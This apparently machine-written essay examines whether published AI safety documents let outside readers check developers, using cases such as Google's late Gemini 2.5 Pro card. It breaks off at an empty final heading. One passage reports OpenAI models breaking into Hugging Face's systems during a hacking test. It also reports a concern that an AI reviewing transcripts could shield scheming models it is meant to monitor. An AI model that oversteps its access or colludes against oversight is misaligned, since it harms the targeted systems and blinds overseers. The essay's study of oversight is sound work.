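# Whether Published AI Safety Documents Turn Outside Experts into Informal Auditors

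## What developers publish and why outsiders are expected to check it

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents about the dangers of those models and the precautions they take. Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind do this partly by choice and partly because several US states now require it. Their readers include academics, journalists, policy researchers and rating groups, which are organisations that score several developers against a common list of criteria. A reader who checks a developer's safety claims without an appointment, a contract or a right to information acts as an informal auditor. An external evaluator, by contrast, is an outside organisation that the developer has given access to a model or internal records. How much of an auditor's work an informal auditor can do depends first on what developers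 publish.

### The documents

A system card is a developer's public report on what a particular model can do, how the developer tested its safety, and which safeguards surround it. Some developers use "model card" to mean much the same thing. Developers normally publish the card with the model, though some have published it late or not at all. In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic proposed that every card summarise the tests, their results and the safeguards, and that developers update it whenever they substantially revise the model. For severe risks, the important part of a card is its dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help someone cause great harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

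A safety framework is a company-wide policy that stays in force between releases and sets out which capabilities count as dangerous, how the company tests for them and what it does when they appear. Twelve companies had such a policy in May 2025, according to Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. A typical entry in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic plans to counter this with automatic filters on the model, controls over which users may bypass them, rewards for people who find ways around them, and protection of the model from theft. Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026, so anyone who checks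 a release against it has to know which version applied on the release date.

Anthropic introduced a newer kind of document, the risk report, when it rewrote its framework in February 2026. A risk report covers every model the company has in public use on a given date, plus any model in internal use that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports. It appears every three to six months, regardless of when models are released. It includes test results, safeguards, Anthropic's estimate of the risk that remains with those safeguards in place, and its reasons for thinking the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic has also committed to listing noteworthy cases in which its practice departed from what the previous report described, which an outsider would struggle to identify alone.

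Anthropic (2026) has since proposed, in its *Advanced AI Framework*, that governments require all three documents from large developers. Under the proposal's unusually exact test for a risk report, a reader with only public information should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach about the same view of the overall risk as someone who had seen everything the developer holds. This is a demanding standard, and only someone who has seen the nonpublic information can tell whether a report meets it.

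### Where the documents came from

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a way to document ordinary machine-learning systems. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, later adapted their list of contents. The list includes basic facts about the model, intended and foreseeable unintended uses, performance across different groups of people and settings, training and testing data, and ethical caveats, but nothing about weapons or loss of control.

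Developers took up the format unevenly, as the examples in NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024) show. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model listed the training data by source, with percentages, but its card for LLaMA 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training method from its technical report on the model. NTIA pointed out that without a standard form, readers who want to check a disclosure struggle to distinguish a deliberate omission from a gap in the developer's own knowledge.

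Two rounds of voluntary promises then extended publication to severe risks. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models, covering safety evaluations and limitations. They separately committed to sharing information about dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments, but not with the public. In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish safety frameworks for severe risks. Anthropic had published the first such framework eight months earlier, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. GovAI also regards these company policies as a foundation for three later laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Anthropic welcomed SB 53 because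 a legal duty stops developers from quietly abandoning publication when models become more capable or competition increases.

### The case for publication

In July 2025, Anthropic proposed that large developers publish their frameworks and system cards and certify that they follow the frameworks, and that the law forbid them to lie about it. Anthropic argued that this would help researchers, governments and the public tell responsible practice from irresponsible practice. An employee who knew a certificate was false would have a definite violation to report, so existing whistleblower protections would apply. Policymakers would also gain evidence on whether to regulate further. The proposal did not include compulsory external testing, and Anthropic described it as an interim step for the months or years it takes industry, government and academia to agree on safety standards and evaluation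 methods.

Outside readers have a fairly small part in this design. They can compare the framework with the system card and notice inconsistencies, but an employee is best placed to expose a false certificate.

In California, an expert group requested by Governor Gavin Newsom in 2024 made a broader recommendation. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and argued that greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust. According to the summary in Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the subjects they want disclosed include risks and their mitigation, cybersecurity, assessments before deployment, effects after it, and how developers obtained their training data. The group's motto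 is "trust but verify", and most of the verification would come from third-party evaluators with legal protection for their work, whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harms after release. Bommasani and colleagues don't think disclosure is enough by itself, and they expect evaluators and whistleblowers to bring out information that developers don't disclose.

Academic work on documentation starts from a similar hope. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) says that documentation can help policymakers and researchers hold companies accountable for the harm their systems do. Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 21 empirical studies of how people use them. They found four ways in the literature that documentation might improve governance. It could inform users about risks, help colleagues work together on them,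 prompt ethical reflection, and improve development practice. None of the four involves an outsider catching a developer's mistake, and even for these four, Winecoff and Bogen found limited direct evidence that documentation leads to better governance. Advocates of publication were therefore relying on a plausible mechanism that researchers had hardly tested, though this is not evidence that outside checking fails.

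### What makes something an audit

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, define an audit as an evaluation of performance against expected behaviour, within a wider process of accountability. They compared audit systems in finance, environmental protection, health care, transport and other fields on five design features: the choice of target and scope, the auditor's independence, the auditor's privileges (such as access to records and protection from retaliation), professional standards, and what must happen after the audit. Their comparison supports a working definition of an auditor as someone who applies a standard, has access to the evidence, is independent of the party under audit, states a conclusion, and triggers some consequence.

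| Element | In established audit systems | For a reader of published safety documents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Rules that exist beforehand, such as the US federal standard for organic food | The developer's own framework, or a standard the reader brings along |
| Access to evidence | Premises, internal records, financial statements | Whatever the developer has published |
| Independence | Varies: in many systems the company chooses and pays its auditor | Often good: the developer neither chooses nor pays the reader |
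| Stated conclusion | An audit report, even where the auditor finds nothing wrong | A criticism, if the reader finds something and writes it up |
| Consequence | In many systems, public disclosure or recommendations for repair | Whatever publicity brings about |

Independence appears to be the informal auditor's main strength. A company does not choose, pay or restrict a hostile academic who reads its system card. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the audited firm did. Car owners who can choose their own inspectors tend to choose lenient ones. If a company picks and pays the auditor and decides what the auditor may examine, the result may be hard to distinguish from the company auditing itself.

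An outside expert also has none of an auditor's access. Every audit system in the survey gives the auditor some otherwise confidential information, and Raji and colleagues call the lack of access to data and systems the most significant vulnerability of AI auditing. They cite a study of monitoring by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, which found that the firm's audits had missed several major violations and attributed this partly to managers who screened the information and interviews beforehand. A system card consists entirely of information that the developer has screened, though not necessarily in bad faith, since someone has to decide what to include.

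Homewood and colleagues distinguish between whether a company follows its safety framework (compliance) and whether the framework, as the company applies it, is good enough to contain the risk (adequacy). Outsiders can check compliance against the framework's text, although Homewood and colleagues think it often remains unclear to outsiders whether companies do what their frameworks say. There is no agreed text for judging adequacy, and Anthropic concedes in its own framework that one party's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Inspectors can disagree even when they share a written standard. In one food safety study that Raji and colleagues cite, inspectors who observed identical conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about how to apply the health code.

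Raji and colleagues credit journalists, academics and non-profit groups with exposing biased algorithms in hiring, criminal justice and public health, and with causing lawsuits, recalls and redesigns, though they note that such work does not conventionally count as auditing. The US standards agency NIST had tested face recognition systems for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, until an outside study called Gender Shades prompted it to do so. Gender Shades tested commercial products directly. Other investigators scraped data from platforms or collected it from volunteers, sometimes under legal threat from the company. These investigators ran their own tests, so their record should not be credited to readers of system cards, who start from the developer's description of a test.

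### A weak claim and a strong claim

Two different claims can hide behind the sentence "publication lets outsiders hold developers to account". The weak claim is that published documents make some faults findable. A single genuine catch is enough to establish it. The strong claim is that publication, together with the scrutiny it attracts, can replace required external testing, and for that a whole series of things has to go right with some regularity:

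1. The developer publishes something checkable. "We tested thoroughly" does not qualify; a threshold and a score might.
2. A competent person reads it, early enough for an objection to matter.
3. That person finds the fault.
4. Other people hear of it, including some whose opinion the developer cares about.
5. The developer responds, by repairing the test, the document or the safeguards.

Each step depends on the ones before it. If, for illustration, each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded, all five succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A required audit makes several of these steps much more likely to succeed, because an auditor has the job of looking, a right to see the evidence and a duty to report.

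A lack of outside criticism is also hard to interpret. An auditor who finds nothing wrong has to say so in writing, which gives readers some information. When no outsider criticises a system card, the card may be sound, its faults may lie in what it omits, or nobody qualified may have read it. The strong claim requires the lack of criticism to be at least somewhat reassuring, which it is only if one knows how many competent people read the card.

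In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) raised a more basic objection before any of these frameworks existed. Writing about algorithms in general, they argued that seeing a system does not guarantee knowing how it works or being able to govern it, though people sometimes equate these. They list ten limitations of transparency. One is that disclosure achieves little where nobody has the power to act on it or the exposed party does not mind exposure, which is a difficulty with the fifth step. They also warn that an organisation can bury important information under a mass of unimportant detail, which affects the third step, and that individuals bear a heavy burden in finding the information, interpreting it and working out why it matters, which affects the second. The weak claim survives the objection, since they accept that looking inside a system can yield insight and prompt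 further investigation. However, they had in mind people who can see inside a system, whereas the reader of a system card sees a description of one.

Neither the California group nor Anthropic has explicitly made the strong claim. It tends to be implied when a law requires publication but no external test, which leaves readers and whistleblowers as the only outside check. Anthropic's 2025 proposal took this approach, but by June 2026 the company had changed its position. Anthropic now writes that "transparency alone is not sufficient" and that "Self-assessment is not enough". It wants the law to make large developers regularly engage at least one independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted reports, have access to the most capable models and publish a review. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it gives the pace of AI progress as the reason. The change is some evidence against the strong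 claim, because Anthropic had argued for publication and would bear the cost of the evaluators, though so would its largest rivals.

Anthropic's own framework does not go quite as far as its advice to governments. Under the July 2026 version, the company must obtain a full external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version is "significantly redacted". A report meets that description if the missing material would matter so much to a reasonable external safety researcher that someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions. If such a reader could make that assessment, Anthropic has no automatic duty to commission a review, and public scrutiny takes its place. This puts the strong claim into practice within limits, since Anthropic says it will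 work toward regular external review in any case, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a part in the company's governance, can demand one. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, its chief executive, its board or the trust decides whether a report is significantly redacted. At least 200 employees receive the full text and can object if they think the public version leaves out too much. Outside readers are poorly placed to know whether it does, because they have only that version.

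## Who reads the documents

Public scrutiny can replace a commissioned review only if competent people do it and keep doing it as new models and framework versions come out. The case for publication assumes that publishing the documents is enough to attract such people. Since 2025 the documents have attracted academics, advocacy groups, a few individual analysts and some reporters, most of whom read them for a research project, a campaign or a news story. The analyst Zach Stein-Perlman probably came closest to checking the major developers' reported tests as a continuing job, but he stopped in September 2025.

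### Academics and advocacy groups

Academics contribute explicit methods that other people can check. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 framework versions from twelve developers and measured how often a developer's account of a revision leaves changes out. Zhu released the coding sheet, so anyone can dispute a particular judgement.

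Both studies cover what companies promise and leave out system cards, so someone else has to check the test results behind a particular release. Studies like these also go out of date when a company revises its framework. Zhu points out that the old score then measures a promise the company no longer makes. Repeating a published study after every revision probably does little for an academic career.

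Nonprofit monitors are better placed to do repetitive work. The Midas Project introduced itself as an AI safety organisation that uses public advocacy to push companies toward stronger self-governance. Its first major campaign targeted Cognition, a coding-agent start-up that had told the public almost nothing about how it would assess risks. The group also runs the AI Policy Watchtower, which logs changes to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. It separately tracks the promises companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and it brought the complaint about OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

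A running log is valuable because the evidence can disappear. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a framework file with changed text at the same web address or under the same version label, so someone who read only the current document would miss the change. Fourteen of the files in Zhu's collection came from the Internet Archive, and Zhu could not retrieve three known versions. The Midas Project is a campaigning organisation with an interest in finding failures, but this matters less for a log of edits than for a grade, since anyone with both texts can confirm that an edit took place. Deciding whether the edit weakened a commitment takes more judgement.

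The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has a more visible political position. In *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, which announced an earlier round of its company grades, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, complained that US AI companies "remain less regulated than restaurants". FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators. These include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, so a company with excellent tests could still lose credit on both.

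Seven outside reviewers assign the grades. They include the computer scientist Stuart Russell; Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford and advises governments and industry; and Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. The reviewers work from evidence that the Future of Life Institute assembles for each company, so the institute's staff probably do much of the direct reading.

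### Analysts, insiders and reporters

Individual analysts choose their own subjects and can publish within days because they don't need a journal's approval, but their errors may go uncorrected until another reader objects. Zvi Mowshowitz covers AI developments in great detail in his newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*. Stein-Perlman published scorecards, criticisms of particular frameworks and comparisons of reported tests. His criteria reflected his own priorities. In the comments under *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, the post that launched his first scorecard, he acknowledged that a version designed to attract attention would focus less on existential risk and use criteria that more people could accept.

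Former employees of a developer have an advantage over other outsiders because they may know how the company runs a test and what its report would normally leave out. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, commented on a draft of Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). Former staff may also have grievances, contractual restrictions or shares in the company they are assessing. In 2024, US senators asked OpenAI to remove any contract terms that it could use to penalise staff who spoke out, including by stopping them from selling shares. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares, which didn't address the question about sales. The Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to speak ill of the company.

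Staff at rival developers may be the best qualified readers, since they run similar tests on similar models. Their motives are mixed, because exposing a competitor's weak testing could help their employer but could also prompt the competitor to examine their employer's next card. Their share of the field's expertise seems to be growing. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a shift of AI safety research from universities to the companies themselves. Every researcher who makes this move gains inside knowledge but can no longer criticise that employer freely. In an exchange on Stein-Perlman's forum page, one person says they want to study whether AI will soon accelerate its own development and think they can do this better at OpenAI. Another replies that independent organisations are good places for that work.

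Donors can have a stake in the companies too. A comment on Stein-Perlman's page recommends selling most of the Anthropic shares intended for longtermist philanthropy (giving that aims to improve the long-run future) as soon as possible. Anthropic's success evidently funds some of this philanthropy, so a nonprofit that criticises Anthropic could depend on donors who gain when the company does well. This doesn't show that any donor has softened a criticism, but a reader who takes no money from a developer may still have financial ties to it.

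Reporters bring a large audience, and some have inside sources, but they may not read the documents themselves. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) relays FLI's grades, its reviewers' complaint that four companies had weakened or dropped commitments to pause, and a quotation from the institute's press release. Such coverage helps a finding reach people whose opinion the companies care about, but even ten articles like this about one index would not add to the number of people who have looked for faults.

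There are fewer independent readers than this roster suggests, because the same people turn up in each other's work. Zhu builds on Stelling and colleagues' assessment and names the Midas Project's log as the nearest earlier effort. Stein-Perlman called xAI's framework "dreadful" in his newsletter, *AI Lab Watch*, and reported that he had heard no disagreement and that Mowshowitz agreed. Agreement among people who read one another and share many concerns is weaker evidence than agreement reached independently.

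### The two trackers that stopped

Stein-Perlman ran two websites by himself. In 2024 he launched AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of what the leading companies were doing about safety. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), he announced that he had redone the scorecard's content from scratch, with a site designed by Lightcone. He wasn't happy with the numerical scores and mostly saw the site as a collection of information, though he thought the scores were much better than any existing substitute.

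He also launched AI Safety Claims in 2025 to examine whether companies' dangerous capability evaluations supported the conclusions the companies drew from them. As far as he knew, almost no one else was publishing such analysis. He planned to add much more content that June and tentatively planned to cover safeguards after that. If he was right, one person was doing most of the public work on the question that matters most for an individual release.

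The work then slowed quickly. Stein-Perlman criticized companies' test reports in a June 2025 forum post and wrote about their safeguards in August. His posts in October and December are about political donations and the tax treatment of giving. The newsletter reached 20 issues, all free to read. The last one, *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, was about the companies' lobbying, and he gave no sign in it that he was about to stop. FLI's July 2026 index lists both sites as last updated in September 2025. Stein-Perlman's profile now describes his work as research for longtermist philanthropy and lists the scorecard's address after the word "Previously".

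He does not seem to have explained publicly why he stopped, though his comments at the launch of the first scorecard may partly explain it. He wrote that a more public version, backed by a credible organisation and scored by recognised experts, would be costly and imperfect, and that he expected someone else to fill the niche soon. FLI's index fits this description fairly well, but it comes out twice a year and covers topics ranging from watermarking to military contracts, so it cannot give each new card the attention that AI Safety Claims was meant to give.

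Nobody had a duty to replace Stein-Perlman, whereas an audit firm that loses an employee still owes its client an audit and has to assign someone else. Publishing the documents had attracted a capable reader for a while, but it could not guarantee that he would continue or that anyone would take over.

### How much there is to read

Safety frameworks alone are a lot to read. Zhu's collection includes nine versions from Anthropic, five from xAI and four from Google DeepMind. To trace the changes in Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, Zhu had to work out what had happened to each of 69 earlier commitments and then search the new text for additions, finding 26. A careful reader has to repeat this for every revision that comes without a marked-up copy showing all the edits.

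System cards come on top of that. If each of the nine companies in FLI's index released one major model every two months, with a card for each, a reader covering them all would have 54 cards a year, about one a week, and would still need to compare each with the framework in force and the previous card. One person might manage this full-time if the cards were short and the person understood biology, cybersecurity and machine learning equally well. Few people do, so a serious check would probably need a small team.

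Half-yearly reviews reduce the workload, but they can be out of date. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026 and published its review in July. Anthropic now revises its framework so often that by the time people read a grade, it can describe a version that has already been replaced.

Readers also focus on the companies that publish the most. The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework at three Chinese developers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, so studies of published frameworks can't cover them. It also urged the French company Mistral to publish a full framework. Similarly, Stein-Perlman noticed in 2025 that he wrote little criticism of xAI and Meta because they did much less on safety that he could write about than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did.

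A company that publishes a detailed card exposes more possible errors than one that publishes a paragraph, which gives companies a reason to publish less. Rating groups partly correct for this by marking down missing documents. Mistral, for example, came last in FLI's index. But outsiders still can't tell from a low grade whether the unpublished tests were sound, or whether they took place.

### Reading with language models

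Language models can relieve some of the shortage of readers. Zhu's study is an unusually well documented example because it records where the models and the author disagreed. In the first pass, Anthropic's Claude matched each commitment in an old framework with its counterpart in the new one, judged whether the commitment had changed, and checked whether the company's own account of the revision mentioned the change. This produced 710 entries with quotations from the texts. Checking every quotation against the originals guarded against invented ones, but it could not show whether Claude had understood what it quoted.

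Zhu then reviewed 244 entries individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot-check of 45 led to one correction. Three further runs by Claude exposed a problem with Zhu's own judgements about whether companies had announced changes. Claude concluded much more often than Zhu that a company had partly announced a change. Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, had fresh copies of Claude code them blind, and revised 125 of the judgements. Without the repeated runs, Zhu would have published a harsher picture of the companies.

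Agreement was weaker when two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries. On the 33 entries where the coder had to choose between announced, partly announced and unannounced, their agreement with Zhu was 0.59 and 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. The two models agreed more with each other, at 0.79. They may both have applied the written instructions more consistently than Zhu did, or they may share habits because the same company trained them. Zhu was the only person who coded the entries, so the study cannot show which explanation is right.

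Claude was also reading Anthropic's own framework. A developer's model might rate its maker leniently, or it might overlook the same gaps as the company because it has learned the company's idea of good safety practice. There is no sign of gross favouritism in Zhu's final counts. Anthropic's accounts missed or only partly identified about 62% of its material changes, compared with 66% for the other developers with such accounts. This is only mildly reassuring, since nobody knows the true figures and Zhu had revised many of the entries. Coding the sample with a model from a different company would have been a better test, and probably an inexpensive one.

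The same difficulty arose in a more serious case after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a July 2026 test of their hacking ability. Outside investigators used AI to analyse the transcripts, and a commenter on Stein-Perlman's forum page objected that the model they used was responsible for some of the bad behaviour. The commenter allowed that this might be fine for now, but argued that the method would fail catastrophically if the models were really scheming together, because the model analysing the transcripts would have a reason to protect the models under investigation.

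Checking a model's quotations gives only limited protection against omissions. A person can verify a flagged passage in a few seconds, but finding one the model missed means reading the whole document, which is the work the model was supposed to save. Readers can reduce the risk by running models from several developers and reading a random sample of the unflagged material themselves. A lone analyst could do this for a system card, but it would be much harder for hundreds of thousands of lines of transcript, which outsiders rarely get to see anyway.

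## Checking whether a safety report appeared on time and in full

Anyone can look up a model's release date and what its developer had promised to publish about it, then check when the safety report came out and whether it covers the promised subjects. This takes no access to the model, little expertise and perhaps an afternoon. It suits reporters particularly well, because a missing document makes a clear story and the company usually feels obliged to comment.

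This check takes some judgment because companies and their critics have disagreed about what counts as a release, what the companies' promises require and which models they cover. The best documented dispute is over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google announced the model on 25 March 2025. *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), the company's announcement, called it Google's most intelligent model and labelled it "experimental". Software developers could use it that day through the Google AI Studio website, and paying subscribers could use it in the Gemini app. By the end of March, Google had opened it to every user of the app (Google, *The latest AI news we announced in March*, 2025) but had not published a model card.

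When Beatrice Nolan and Jeremy Kahn of the business magazine Fortune asked about the card, a Google spokesperson told them on 2 April that the company had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google had still not published the card, and in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) compared this with the company's earlier promises. At the White House in 2023, Google had agreed to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct later that year and at Seoul in 2024, where it also agreed to explain what part governments and other outsiders play in its risk assessments. Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American government testing institutes had examined the new model, and Google did not answer.

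Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. Fortune counted six pages, much of which covered scores in mathematics, coding and similar subjects. The only numerical safety results were five automated measurements, all given as changes from the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. For instance, the rate of answers that broke Google's content rules fell by 3.6 percentage points for text prompts and 4.2 points for prompts with images. Google left out the starting rates, so readers could not work out how often the new model broke the rules.

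The White House promise also lists what a report should contain, so a reader can check for each item. Google had agreed to cover its safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The safety evaluations were to include those for dangerous capabilities, where Google could responsibly disclose them. The April card has the five measurements and a short passage on limitations. It has nothing on fairness or bias, and Google notes that its figures exclude adversarial testing. It gives no results for dangerous capabilities, only a line in a list of test types that mentions evaluations under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on severe risks. Google promised a detailed technical report after the 2.5 series became generally available, and separate reports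 on dangerous capability evaluations, one of them "coming soon".

Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, report that he considered two explanations. Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or even by mid-April. Or it might have finished them and adopted a new policy of withholding results until it released a model to all its users. The second explanation fits poorly with Google's own recap of March, which indicates that every user of the Gemini app already had the model.

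Unfinished testing is harder to confirm or rule out, because an outsider can establish when a company published a document but not when it ran the tests. In the card, Google listed the severe-risk evaluations among those it had run "prior to release". But by then it was calling the model a "preview" and no longer "experimental", so "release" could refer to either version.

Google also told Fortune that it would publish its more complete kind of safety report "once per model family". Bankston pointed out that Google might then publish no separate results for versions adapted to tasks such as coding or cybersecurity, though an adapted model can behave very differently from the original.

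*Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) reports that Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, objected that Google had released too little information, too late, for anyone to verify whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, pointed out that Google had not published results of dangerous capability tests for ten months. It last did so in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February.

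According to Gülen, the critics also said that the card did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework. The card dated 16 April does mention it, in one line. The critics may have missed the line, Google may have added it without changing the date, or Gülen may have misreported a complaint that the card gave no results under the framework. The lack of results is a fair complaint in any case. Still, somebody probably got a simple point about a short document wrong, even though checking what a report contains is the easy part of auditing it.

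Google filled much of the gap later. On 28 April, 34 days after the release, it added a 17-page document with details of particular evaluations, according to TIME. Google concluded in it that the model had improved significantly in areas including hacking but was not yet dangerous. The technical report followed in late June, about three months after the release. The Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes Google's tests of the model's abilities in weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and deception. The model reached none of the levels that Google's framework treats as critical. The dates alone cannot show that criticism produced these documents, because Google had called a report "forthcoming" before Fortune's first story ran.

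On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK released *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The signatories, who now number 63, include a former defence secretary and the Bishop of Oxford. Volunteers had emailed their representatives to ask them to sign, so the signatures gave the complaint political weight but don't amount to 60 separate checks. The letter also simplifies the timeline. It says a minimal card appeared after a month, but Google published the first card after just over three weeks and the 17-page addition after nearly five. It doesn't mention the June report.

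### When Google released the model, and what it had promised

Google's defence was partly that the model was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch on 3 April that the company uses experimental releases to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card at the production launch. This policy would be reasonable for a trial with a few hundred users, because a card at that stage would describe a model that was about to change.

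The trial of Gemini 2.5 Pro was not limited in that way. TIME reports that hundreds of millions of free users received it days before Doshi gave her explanation. Google's announcement calls the experimental version "our first 2.5 release". The benchmark scores in the April card came from a model whose identifier ends in "exp-03-25", the experimental version of 25 March, so Google considered that version close enough to the preview to stand in for it. A safety report is meant to inform people about a model that they, or others who might misuse it, can already use. By that standard, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March.

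Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's public list, has no card for an earlier model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, because, according to a footnote, Google released it "as an experimental model only". If a card is due only at the production launch, a model that stays experimental never needs one, however many people use it.

Whether Google broke a promise is harder to settle than whether it was late. In April a Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate", and in August Google told TIME that it was fulfilling them. In Google's favour, none of the passages Fortune quotes from the three agreements sets a deadline. Google had agreed to publish reports on its major models, and it did publish one. Requiring a report on the day of release might also push a company to rush its tests or write them up badly.

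On the other hand, most people who hear a company promise a safety report on each new model will expect the report around the time the model is released. If Google meant "within three months", it could have said so. The lack of a deadline is also a much better excuse for a late report than it would be for late tests, because Google had promised at Seoul to assess risks before deployment.

Google's position is weakest on outside testing. It had agreed to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in its assessments, but in April it would not tell reporters whether any government institute had tested the model. In the 28 April document, it mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. Google told TIME only in August that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said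 the institute had received the model only after 25 March.

Google also said that month that its models undergo checks by the institute and others, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". This may be accurate, but the institute's tests came too late to affect the decision to release the model. The Seoul commitments ask for outside evaluation only "as appropriate", so Google did not clearly break that clause. But for five months it gave the public no proper account of who had tested the model, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to give one.

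The parliamentarians asked Google to treat public access as deployment, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and the dates of their work. These steps would make later checks easier. A fixed definition and a deadline, for example, would have quickly settled the argument over "experimental".

### Other late, thin or missing reports

In February 2025, OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. Its safety report came 22 days later, the same delay as Google's first card. According to TIME, OpenAI defended itself by saying it had done "rigorous safety testing". Both companies responded to complaints about publication by saying they had done testing. That may well be true, but outsiders need the overdue reports to check it.

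OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks. The argument has some merit, because the White House promise covers only models more powerful than the state of the art, and OpenAI did publish a report on o3 and o4-mini. If those stronger models were safe enough to release, GPT-4.1 probably was too.

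But a model that scores lower than other models on many benchmarks can still be better at something dangerous, and its safeguards may be worse. Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than its older GPT-4o, for which OpenAI had found certain risks to be below the level that would rule out release. Without a report, nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1's risks exceeded that level.

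Meta did publish a card for Llama 4. It was about as long and detailed as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and AI safety researchers criticised it too. Fortune's coverage includes no reply from Meta. Meta had also made the White House promise, so it had agreed to the same list of contents. But the list doesn't set how much detail each subject needs, so it is less clear when a card is too thin than when it is late.

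xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025, and TIME reported on 29 August that it had yet to publish any safety report on the model. TIME gives no explanation from xAI. A finding that a document does not exist depends on how thoroughly someone looked, and it can go out of date the next day. Reporters also make mistakes about the other half of the comparison. TIME and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, both place the Seoul summit in February 2024, three months too early. The error is harmless here, but it would matter for a model that came out between the two dates.

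Google's list has 16 cards for Gemini models dated 2026, many of them for small or specialised versions. So Google now publishes cards for individual variants, though the existence of a card doesn't show that Google tested the variant separately for dangerous capabilities. The list is also little use for checking whether cards appeared on time, because it gives only the date of each card's latest version. For example, it dates the Gemini 2.5 Pro card 27 June 2025 and doesn't show the card of 16 April or the three-week delay before it.

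The same problem makes a recent case impossible to judge from the list. 9to5Google reported on 30 September 2026 that Google had announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, and the list dates the model's card to 13 October. Google may have published the card 13 days late, or it may have published one on time and revised it afterwards. Someone who had saved the page on 30 September could tell which. Like the changes to safety frameworks that the Midas Project logs, lateness can be much harder to establish a year later than at the time.

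### The count of Chinese releases

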